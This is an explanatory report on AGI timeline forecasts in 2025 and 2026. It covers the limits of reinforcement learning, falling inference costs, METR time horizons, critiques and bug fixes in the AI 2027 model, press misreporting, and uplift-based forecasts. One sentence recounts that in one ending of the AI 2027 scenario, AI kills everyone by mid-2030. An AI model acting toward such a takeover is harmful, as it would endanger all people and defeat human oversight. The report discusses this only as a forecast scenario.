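Most of the gain from longer thinking depended on training, which taught the model to make good use of 30 times as many tokens. Several AI researchers told Wiblin something similar after his January essay. Older models almost never succeeded at software tasks that took a person more than about ten minutes, however long they were allowed to think, while newer ones could often do tasks that take hours. Epoch AI agreed that reinforcement learning had enabled models to do some tasks that they could not have done before with any amount of thinking. Ord's percentages are better read as a measure of how much of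 the improvement companies have to pay for again with each question than of how much training mattered.

### One bit per attempt

Ord also argued that a model learns little from each attempt at a problem in reinforcement learning. During pre-training, the model predicts the next token of a text and then sees the correct one, so it gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, it may write thousands or millions of tokens before finding out whether the answer was right, and it isn't told which step was the mistake or the breakthrough.

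If the model has a probability *p* of succeeding, the information in a right-or-wrong result, measured in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An attempt provides the most information, one bit, when the model's chance of success, *p*, is 0.5. A model that already succeeds 99% of the time gets only 0.08 bits from each attempt, which could make it expensive to train models to the reliability that many jobs need.

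In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimated that a model learns about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. A model that knew nothing could learn up to 16 bits from a token, but it soon gets good at predicting the next token, so it learns less from each one. He checked the estimate against GPT-4, whose weights can hold perhaps 3 × 10¹³ bits and which trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or about 3 bits per token.

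Reasoning models from the time of o1 wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so they got less than 0.0001 bits per token. For the longest software tasks that o3 could do about half the time, Ord guessed that an attempt took a million tokens. The ratio between the two kinds of training is then

$$\frac{3 \text{ bits per token}}{1 \text{ bit per } 10^6 \text{ tokens}} = 3 \times 10^6$$

Reinforcement learning on these tasks therefore provides roughly a millionth as much information as pre-training for the same computation.

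The estimate assumes that each attempt is graded pass or fail. Partial credit would provide more information, though Ord doubted that a model could use more than a few extra bits. The estimate also compares the maximum a model could learn from each kind of training, and it may learn much less from either. The figure of a million tokens per attempt is uncertain too. METR let o3 use up to 16 million tokens on each task, including those it read, but Ord didn't know how many it typically wrote.

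More importantly, information varies greatly in usefulness. Ord pointed out that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty website comment is worth very little. So a model that gets a millionth as much information won't necessarily improve only a millionth as much. If it did, reinforcement learning could hardly have produced o1 and o3 with less computation than pre-training. The estimate is better evidence that training will get harder as tasks get longer, because a model practising month-long projects might get one bit of information for each simulated month of work.

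80,000 Hours later added a note, citing Epoch AI, that the data behind the one-millionth estimate was thin. But Epoch AI had criticised a different figure, the 10,000-fold one that Ord took from OpenAI's charts. The one-millionth estimate comes from counting tokens.

### Did skill at mathematics carry over?

Most work is harder to score than mathematics or code. Early in 2025, many people in the industry hoped this wouldn't matter, because a model that learned to reason well about mathematics might reason well about everything. Training models to follow instructions was a precedent, since that skill had carried over surprisingly well to almost anything users asked for.

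Wiblin reported that reasoning models became much better at mathematics, logic and programming, but that these gains did not carry over to practical tasks. The models still could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company told him that this had led them to expect AGI later, because such carry-over had been one plausible route to very rapid progress.

Ord suggested the small amount of information was responsible. Broad pre-training had given models abilities that nobody planned, but reinforcement learning can take a model past human ability at one task while teaching it little about others. Google DeepMind's early game-playing systems were an extreme case, because training on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another. He expected fewer surprises from new models, and thought high scores on the tests companies trained for would mean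 less than before.

Ord called this a hypothesis, and much of the evidence for weak carry-over in 2025 was anecdotal. Benchmarks did show uneven gains. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the increase in training computation that would have had the same benefit as reasoning. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this increase was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI had reportedly found hardly any improvement in personal writing.

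Results at the end of the year were better. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, expert judges had rated GPT-5's work at least as good as a professional's 38.8% of the time. Four months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported 70.9% for the new model. GDPval includes work such as sales presentations, whose quality no program can check, so the gain showed that progress was possible outside mathematics and code. But OpenAI had designed GPT-5.2 with professional work in mind and given it tools that GPT-5 lacked, so the improvement may not have carried over from gains in other areas.

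Wiblin thought the same was true of the coding agents that impressed programmers that winter, since Anthropic had trained its models specifically to work alone. This matters for forecasts because training that carries over to other tasks could improve hundreds of skills at once, without a practice environment for each.

### The falling price of a fixed result

Ord's argument about thinking time rested partly on its cost, and looked weaker once analysts tracked the price of a given result over time. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to pass ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. According to 80,000 Hours, the model's notes on a question were as long as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro did as well for about $11 per question, a reduction that OpenAI calculated as roughly 390-fold.

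Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. For example, in April 2025 o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens for the same score. Each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

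*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) later put the average fall in price at 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) highlighted a larger fall from the same research. Getting 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 in mid-2026, about 725 times less. At the average rate, the price would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

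These figures suggest that high costs would delay the use of a new ability rather than prevent it. If a task costs *C* when AI can first do it, and is worth doing at a price of *A*, the wait in years is

$$\frac{\log(C/A)}{\log r}$$

where *r* is the factor by which the price falls each year. Suppose the first AI able to do a $5,000 job charges $50,000 for it. At 5-fold a year the wait is about 17 months, and at 13-fold it is 11 months.

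Epoch AI warned that its estimate might be too optimistic for real work. Companies often cut costs by training a small model to imitate a large one, but the small model tends to do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar tasks. A model may also need to be a certain minimum size to work well on its own. The falling price of last year's abilities also doesn't show how hard it will be to develop the next ones.

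### What an hour of AI work costs

Ord suspected that the rising time horizons on METR's graph were costing more and more to achieve. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), he estimated an hourly rate for each model by dividing the cost of reaching its time horizon by the length of that horizon.

Using a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 results, Ord estimated that human software engineers cost about $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as a person. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. If this continued, AI would be able to do long tasks well before anyone could afford to use it for them. Ord warned that METR had estimated OpenAI's prices from those of o1, and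 that the true costs might be several times lower.

Greenblatt (2026) thought that Ord was combining two causes of rising bills. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argued that the cost of AI should be judged against the cost of a person doing the same task. Suppose a model does a $100 job for $3. If its successor does a $1,000 job for $30, the bill is ten times larger, but AI still costs 3% as much as a person. If the successor needs $300, some of the improvement came from extra thinking, and a few more such increases would make AI more expensive than a person. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 resembled the $30 case, though the gold-medal results in mathematics probably relied on much more thinking.

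Redwood Research then measured this ratio on METR's tasks, using those close to each model's 50% horizon and estimating the cost from the number of tokens. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that the cost of successful AI work had stayed at around 3% of the human cost even as the tasks got longer. When Redwood excluded successes that cost more than 1/32 of what a person would charge, the horizon still doubled about every three months.

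The two results differ mainly because Ord divided a spending limit by the time horizon. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, which need a higher limit, so Ord's method overstated the cost of shorter tasks. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but the spending limit had to be above $10 before its measured horizon reached that range.

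Redwood's method has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out failures. If half of all attempts fail and failures cost as much as successes, each success costs about 6% of the human price. Someone also has to check which attempts succeeded, and an expert's time could easily cost more than the AI's. Even so, checking could cost several times as much as the AI and the total would still be well below the human price. Wiblin withdrew much of his January argument and no longer expected the cost of thinking to hold AI back much in the next few years, though he noted that this was one analysis of one benchmark.

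The 3% figure also means that companies could give a model about 30 times as much thinking time before it cost as much as a person. They might do this for especially valuable work, such as AI research. The improvement would be one-off and possibly small, and it would use up AI's cost advantage.

### How much of the argument survived 2026

The prediction of slower progress did not come true in 2026. Two years after o1's release, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index were still rising at the faster pace that began with that model, though a one-off gain should have worn off by then. Wiblin had admitted in January that he wasn't confident in the argument, because companies had run into diminishing returns several times before and had always found something else to scale up.

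In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord said in February 2026 that his predictions were more about "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", partly because a lot of new computing power was about to become available. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing power worldwide grew 2.6-fold in a year and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Ord's forecast is still unresolved, and his point that cheap increases in reinforcement learning must eventually run out is hard to dispute. That limits one method of improving models, though, and better training methods or new pre-training could make up for it.

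The idea that skills carry over only weakly has held up best, and the struggles of the AI-run café and shop fit it. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees. This is a reason to expect a longer wait for AI that can do nearly every job, though not necessarily for automated AI research, as Patel had come to think.

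## How far did forecasts move in 2025, and why?

During 2025, several well-known forecasts of AGI moved back by two to four years. AI models' inability to learn on the job, METR's programming trial, GPT-5 and the cost of longer thinking gave forecasters reasons to expect a delay. But the best-documented forecasts, those of the AI Futures Project, moved mainly because the team found mistakes and omissions in the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*.

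### The dates

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, which they now define as TED-AI. 80,000 Hours reports how the forecast changed on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. The forecasters predict when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system.

| Forecast | Around the start of 2025 | During 2025 | January 2026 |
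|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2027 | 2028 (February), end of 2029 (August), about 2030 (November) | December 2030 |
| Lifland, AGI | 2032 | 2031 (April), 2033 (July), 2035 (November) | January 2035 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | July 2031 | not given | November 2033 |

If a forecast that gives only a year means the middle of that year, as the AI Futures Project assumes, Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years in twelve months. In January 2025 he thought AGI was about two and a half years away, and a year later he thought it was five years away. Lifland's median also moved three and a half years, in the nine months after April 2025, when it was at its earliest. The Metaculus forecast moved two years and four months.

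Kokotajlo and Lifland gave reasons for most of these changes. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 because Lifland and Jurkovic had persuaded him that AI would still have a lot to learn after mastering the RE-Bench research tasks. He suspected he found this convincing partly because gains from pre-training had slowed. In August he moved again after talking to Greenblatt. Lifland moved in July after corrections to the timelines model and METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down. In November, Lifland moved to 2035 after seeing early results from a new model.

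Some forecasters did not change their forecasts. Wildeford kept a median of 2033 after GPT-5. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028 since 2001, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted it for 2029 since 1999. Both started from estimates of how much computation the brain does. Their dates look good compared with what most people expected at the time, but the method doesn't always lead to the same answer. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who pioneered it, predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040.

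The medians also leave out how uncertain the forecasters were. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that it would still not exist in 2050.

### How the first model worked

The original model used computer simulation to estimate when a company would have a superhuman coder. It had two methods, one based on METR's time horizons and the other on RE-Bench. Each run used values, such as the doubling time, drawn at random from ranges the forecasters had chosen, and thousands of runs produced a distribution of dates.

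Both methods calculated how long the remaining work would take at the 2024 pace of progress, then shortened it to allow for AI's help with AI research. In Lifland's version, AI made algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast at the start, and this multiplier grew as more of the work was completed, reaching 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrived. Without this adjustment, Lifland's median under the RE-Bench method was about four years later.

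The forecasters had little data on how much AI was speeding up research, and none on how much a superhuman coder would speed it up. They also had to guess whether growth in the time horizon would accelerate. Lifland and Jurkovic later added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the forecast's model had a weak theoretical basis and that nobody had properly checked it against past data.

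titotal's main target was the accelerating curve. *AI 2027* described it only in words, so titotal worked out the formula:

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{n(t)}, \qquad n(t) = \frac{\log(1 - \alpha t/T_0)}{\log(1 - \alpha)}$$

Here *H*₀ is the time horizon at the start, *T*₀ is the time the first doubling takes, and α is the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the one before. The number of doublings completed by time *t*, *n*(*t*), becomes infinite when *t* reaches *T*₀/α, which is 45 months with the forecasters' values.

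The starting horizon has no effect on that date. An AI that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could do 15-minute tasks. In the full simulation, a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date stayed in mid-2026.

Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability of acceleration, because the arguments for acceleration apply mainly to long tasks. That is reasonable, but the original program used the same probability whatever the starting horizon was.

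METR's data were not enough to determine which curve was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, and they matched the past almost equally well. By 2030, one put the time horizon at infinity and the other at only a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data points to trust. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. titotal endorsed none of them, and the AI Futures Project said it liked this part of the critique.

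The critique also found places where the published description did not match the calculation:

- **RE-Bench.** The forecasters fitted a curve to AI's scores, which suggested that AI would match the best humans in 2026. The simulation never used this curve. It used each forecaster's own range of dates, which for Lifland ran from September 2025 to January 2031.
- **The public graph.** The team had shared a graph of an accelerating time horizon as the prediction of *AI 2027*, and compared new models with it. Lifland confirmed that the simulation hadn't produced it and that it was only meant to give a rough idea. Its caption said that each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%.

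titotal also objected that the forecasters had chosen the upper limit of the RE-Bench curve themselves, and showed that fitting the limit to the data would put it close to AI's score at the time, about 0.6. That was clearly too low, because the best tenth of human attempts scored above 1.2. The forecasters had good reason to reject the fitted limit, but they should have made it clearer that the dates came from their own judgement.

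In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz was grateful for the critique but thought its standard for matching past data was sometimes too strict.

### A bug worth nine months

titotal's most useful test was to run the model backwards. The results implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster.

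A bug caused much of this mismatch. The forecasters had meant the program to increase only the part of the speed-up above 1, which would rise from 0.1 to 7.5. The program increased the whole number instead, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the two calculations give

$$\text{intended: } 1 + 0.1\sqrt{\frac{7.5}{0.1}} = 1.87 \qquad\qquad \text{actual: } 1.1\sqrt{\frac{8.5}{1.1}} = 3.06$$

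Algorithms account for only half of AI progress in the model, so the bug made overall progress at this point about twice as fast as in 2024, instead of 1.4 times as fast. The faulty version also puts AI's effect on the speed of research below 1 in 2022, which would mean AI was slowing research down. Fixing the bug made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

Lifland had already made other changes in an update dated May 2025, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. These moved the median under the time-horizon method by 18 months. The largest change, which moved it by 13 months, was to allow for diminishing returns, since researchers make the easier discoveries first and later ones take more work.

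For example, suppose that software improves by the same amount each time the total research ever done on it doubles, which normally takes two years. If AI permanently doubles every researcher's productivity, the total eventually becomes twice what it would have been. This extra doubling puts the company two years ahead, but software then improves at the old rate. In the original model, the same AI would have made software improve twice as fast forever.

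The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, reported the combined effects on the forecast. With Lifland's estimates, the median date for a superhuman coder under the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

The corrections were large, but they did not show that a superhuman coder in 2027 was impossible or even very unlikely. The corrected model's result was also close to Lifland's published forecast of 2030, in which he had already allowed for mistakes.

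After more thought, the team decided that Lifland's estimate of a 45% chance that growth would accelerate had been too low. It still argued that very long tasks need few extra skills, but titotal's curves show how much a forecast depends on when and how strongly growth accelerates.

They also disagreed about whether to use such a model at all. titotal thought that nobody should base life decisions on it, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project agreed about the plans but said that people can't avoid making some guess about when AGI will arrive. Law school, for instance, costs a lot now and pays off over a whole career, so someone who ignores AGI when deciding whether to go is in effect assuming that it is far away.

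### The model of December 2025

On 31 December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its original model with the AI Futures Model. The new model still relies on METR's time horizons, but it links them to "effective compute" instead of extending their trend over time. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms let a company get the same results with half the computation, its effective compute doubles even if it buys no new chips.

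The model then works as a loop:

1. More effective compute gives AI a longer time horizon for coding, and better research taste.
2. AI does more of the company's coding, so researchers can set up experiments faster. With better taste, the company also learns more from each experiment.
3. The company finds better algorithms sooner, which increases effective compute and starts the loop again.

Three things slow the loop down. Good ideas get harder to find, as in Lifland's May update. Experiments need scarce computing power as well as code. Computing power and research staff may also grow more slowly as companies run short of money, electricity and people to hire.

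At first, people still make most of the research decisions. The model estimates how long AI will take, after the company has an Automated Coder, to match the research taste of the best human researcher and so fully automate AI research. After that, AI improves itself without human help.

Under the original model's assumptions, this last stage kept accelerating, with each doubling of research speed taking about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model, with Lifland's central estimates, better taste alone no longer produces this acceleration, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Growth in computing power still contributes to progress, and doublings do get faster in 38% of simulations.

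### Why the new model gave later dates

To compare the two models, the AI Futures Project set every input to Lifland's central estimate and calculated when each would predict a superhuman coder. The old time-horizon method gave January 2027 if growth accelerated and September 2028 if it was steady. The new model gave December 2031, which is between three and five years later. The team broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

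| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power | 1 year |
| New estimates, mostly of how the time horizon will grow | 1 year |

The first row includes diminishing returns and the bug that titotal's critique exposed. The five years therefore overlap with the 27 months of earlier corrections, so adding the two would count some mistakes twice.

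The forecasters then adjusted the model's results. With Lifland's estimates, the model gave a date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but he moved this to mid-2032, mainly because the model might still contain mistakes and companies might run short of training data. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085. In April 2025 he had expected AGI one year after the superhuman coder. He now expected it two and a half years after the Automated Coder, partly because the Automated Coder is an easier milestone.

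Kokotajlo mostly followed the model, although he felt that "we just aren't more than 5 years away from the AC milestone", noting how much progress the previous five years had brought. He trusted the model's forecast of when automated coding would arrive more than its forecast of what would happen afterward.

His own estimates still depended heavily on the shape of METR's trend. He estimated that the Automated Coder would arrive in about 2029 if growth accelerated, in 2034 if growth was steady, and in 2030 if growth held steady at the recent pace of one doubling every four months. The choice of assumption could move the forecast by as much as all the improvements to the model had.

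### How much was new evidence?

The AI Futures Project said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had, and its breakdown supports this. The clearest effect of new evidence is in the last row of the table. The 80% time horizon grew more slowly than the team had expected, which added about 0.6 of a year to the forecast. That figure may be too high, because the calculation left out a strong result at 50% reliability from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

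Some of the modelling changes also reflected new evidence. The team later acknowledged that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, because METR's trial had not yet come out. It put the speed-up at the end of 2025 at about what it had originally estimated for the start of the year. But with more care, the team could have avoided the bug and allowed for diminishing returns from the beginning, because neither required evidence from 2025.

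Comparing actual progress in 2025 with the AI 2027 scenario gives another estimate of the effect of new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same progress would take about 35 months, until March 2028. Slower progress therefore accounts for about one year of delay, or less if *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was right to revise the pace to 70 to 90%. This assumes that progress stays at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, but the delay could be longer if AI research doesn't accelerate as it does in the scenario.

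Progress in 2025 was slow only compared with *AI 2027*. A survey at the start of the year asked people to predict AI's benchmark scores and the revenue of AI companies. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the survey's organisers, reviewed the results. According to 80,000 Hours, the benchmark forecasts were about right on average. The forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30 billion. These results alone gave someone with typical forecasts in January 2025 little reason to push back their AGI forecast by several years.

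The Metaculus forecast is harder to explain, because it combines the judgements of people who don't have to give reasons. A bug in one team's program can't have affected it much, except through people who copied that team's dates. 80,000 Hours thought the change reflected the industry's mood, as people noticed that AI was far less useful at work than it looked in demonstrations. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, told the Guardian that people were pushing their dates back as they realised "how jagged AI performance is". Both explanations fit the evidence about practical work, but neither shows how much of the delay on Metaculus was justified.

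### What the newspapers reported

In January 2026, newspapers presented the new model as a major retreat by Kokotajlo. The Guardian reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". It gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, which arrives at the end of 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario. The Irish Examiner ran the same article under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and TechCentral.ie repeated the comparison on 7 January.

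This comparison contained two mistakes. First, 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode when *AI 2027* came out, while the new dates were close to medians, so the comparison would show a delay even if a forecaster had not changed anything. Second, reporters had taken the new dates from the model's website, which by default showed results based on Lifland's estimates rather than Kokotajlo's. Lifland had expected AGI later than Kokotajlo all along.

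Comparing each person's medians gives a much smaller change:

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports, superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | about 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median, AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median, AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |

The Guardian's story included better information than its headline. It said that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had later dates. It also quoted Kokotajlo as saying that their forecasts had been later than 2027 from the start and were now "a bit longer still".

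Inc. magazine made a worse mistake in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), reporting that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. That does not happen in *AI 2027*, where AI kills everyone by the middle of 2030 in one of the two endings. Kokotajlo had never been confident that even AGI would arrive in 2027.

The AI Futures Project published a correction on 27 January, naming stories in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror. It accepted some blame for the confusion between mode and median because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. It changed the website to show results based on Kokotajlo's estimates and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten had at least hinted at the problem by subtitling the original announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

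## Why did forecasts shorten again in 2026?

In January 2026, while newspapers were reporting that AGI had been delayed, some forecasters were moving their dates earlier again. AI had become good enough to carry out large programming projects. By autumn there was also evidence from inside Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI research. In November, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues forecast that AI would probably be able to take over that research in 2027.

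### Coding agents become useful

The change began with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. According to Wiblin, tens of thousands of programmers found during December that they could leave it to work through a substantial project. Some showed off games and apps it had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt. Karpathy, who in October had expected making agents work to take a decade, now wrote that "some powerful alien tool was handed around".

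Karpathy had changed his mind about whether coding agents were useful, which is a separate question from when AGI will arrive. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose that winter at the same fast pace as it had since September 2024, and agents had gradually become reliable enough to be worth using. Someone who followed the index had less reason to be surprised than someone who judged AI by whether it could do useful work.

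Customers' spending was harder to dismiss as enthusiasm. By early February, nine months after its release, Claude Code was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion. Anthropic's total revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May, and the company was probably charging more than twice what it cost to answer each request. The price of renting an H100, an AI chip from 2022, rose by half after December, even though much better chips were available. However, these growth rates cover only a few months. Wiblin calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at that rate, it would equal world GDP in early 2028.

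### The April forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI, their definition of AGI, moved about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. This undid about half of the delay the two had added during 2025.

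One reason was that Kokotajlo and Lifland raised their estimates of how fast METR's time horizon was growing. In December, both had used a median doubling time of 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now used 4 months and Lifland 4.5, because METR's larger set of tasks showed a faster trend and new models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had kept up with it. Eight doublings take 44 months at the old pace and 32 at Kokotajlo's new one.

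Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he was so impressed by Opus 4.6. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the pace he now assumed.

The forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who still expected automated AI research soon, and sooner than the forecasters did. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be good evidence against it, so the fact that some did was slight evidence for it.

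In 2025, the group moved its dates later, mainly because of mistakes in its own model. In April 2026, it moved them 18 months earlier, mostly because agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months, which is a short period on which to base a change that large.

### Months of work on tasks that AI can check

Ryan Greenblatt made a similar change that spring. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he reported raising his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30% ("perhaps 26%", according to a footnote). He gave 30% for a slightly easier milestone, at which a company would be better off dismissing all its human AI researchers than going back to the AI of 2020.

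Several models had beaten Greenblatt's expectations, but he was most surprised by what AI could do when it could easily check its own work. He wrote a program to coordinate AI agents and keep them working, then gave them two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. The agents did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, the result matched or beat a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and poor code.

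The agents could work for so long because they wrote tests and kept changing the program to do better on them. The tests exposed mistakes, and the agents had plenty of time to fix them. An agent that could notice and repair all its mistakes could complete tasks of any length. Greenblatt guessed that the 50% time horizon on such tasks, provided they needed few new ideas, was already between a month and several years. That was about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, while he had expected it to be only about four times.

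It was also an example of the accelerating growth that *AI 2027* had assumed and that Greenblatt had expected to start later. But it applied to only one kind of work. AI companies' experiments are often expensive, and researchers need good judgement to decide which are worth running. When Greenblatt gave the same program an AI research task, improving something that people had already optimised well, it made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. It spent most of its time on small adjustments instead of looking for better ideas.

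He found that AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its ability to work alone. At the time, he thought AI would take at least several years to match the best researchers at choosing experiments, so he still considered it much more likely than not that full automation would come after 2028.

Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher then working for the US government, was more alarmed. In a personal statement in March, which Wiblin quotes, he said people were "flying blind" because they no longer had strong quantitative evidence that transformative AI wasn't coming soon. He wrote that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends". This is a weaker claim than calling such timelines likely, but in 2025 many people had treated the trends as a reason to rule them out.

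Wiblin agreed with Christiano and moved his own dates about a year earlier, which he thought was typical of people who followed AI closely. In July he said he would be shocked if AI fully automated its own research in 2026, could imagine it in 2027, and found it plausible in 2028.

### Forecasting from uplift and revenue

Forecasting from the time horizon had a basic weakness, because nobody knew how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. In August, the AI Futures Project added two other methods, explained in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

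Its favourite was based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at a leading company. If the uplift is *u*, then *u* − 1 is the part that AI adds. The simple version of the method assumes that this part keeps doubling at a constant rate until the uplift reaches *U*, the level expected of an Automated Coder. If each doubling takes *d* months, the wait is

$$d \times \log_2\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right)$$

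Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, and that the part AI added was doubling every five months. It therefore had to grow from 1 to 19:

$$5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{19}{1}\right) \approx 5 \times 4.2 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

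| Input | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.7 | 4.8 | 24 months | August 2028 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 8 months | 4.2 | 34 months | June 2029 |
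| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The last row shows the method's main advantage, which is that the date depends little on the uplift assumed for an Automated Coder. The project's full model suggested an uplift of 32, but using that instead of 20 delays the date by only about four months. The current uplift and its doubling time affect the date more, and both are hard to measure.

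Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 was a compromise between several figures. Anthropic's staff had given an average of 4 in an April survey. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research work, and coding is probably the part of that work that AI speeds up most. Kokotajlo took 1.04, from METR's second trial of programmers, as a rough lower bound.

The estimate of the doubling time depended even more on surveys. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 1.25 and then, seven months later, 4. The part AI added had therefore grown from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Claude Mythos Preview, a new and unusually capable model, had temporarily put Anthropic ahead of its long-term trend, and correcting for this gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised his estimate to five months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the uplift was growing more slowly.

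He accepted that employees probably exaggerate, but argued that this wouldn't affect the trend much unless the exaggeration was growing. It might well have grown as people became more excited about AI. If the first answer was right but the true uplift in April was 2, the part AI added (the uplift minus 1) had quadrupled instead of growing twelvefold. The doubling time before any correction for Mythos would then be 3.5 months instead of two. The result is even more sensitive to errors in the starting figure, because subtracting 1 from a number close to 1 magnifies any error. METR's first trial measured an uplift below 1 among programmers who believed it was 1.25, and the formula doesn't work for an uplift below 1.

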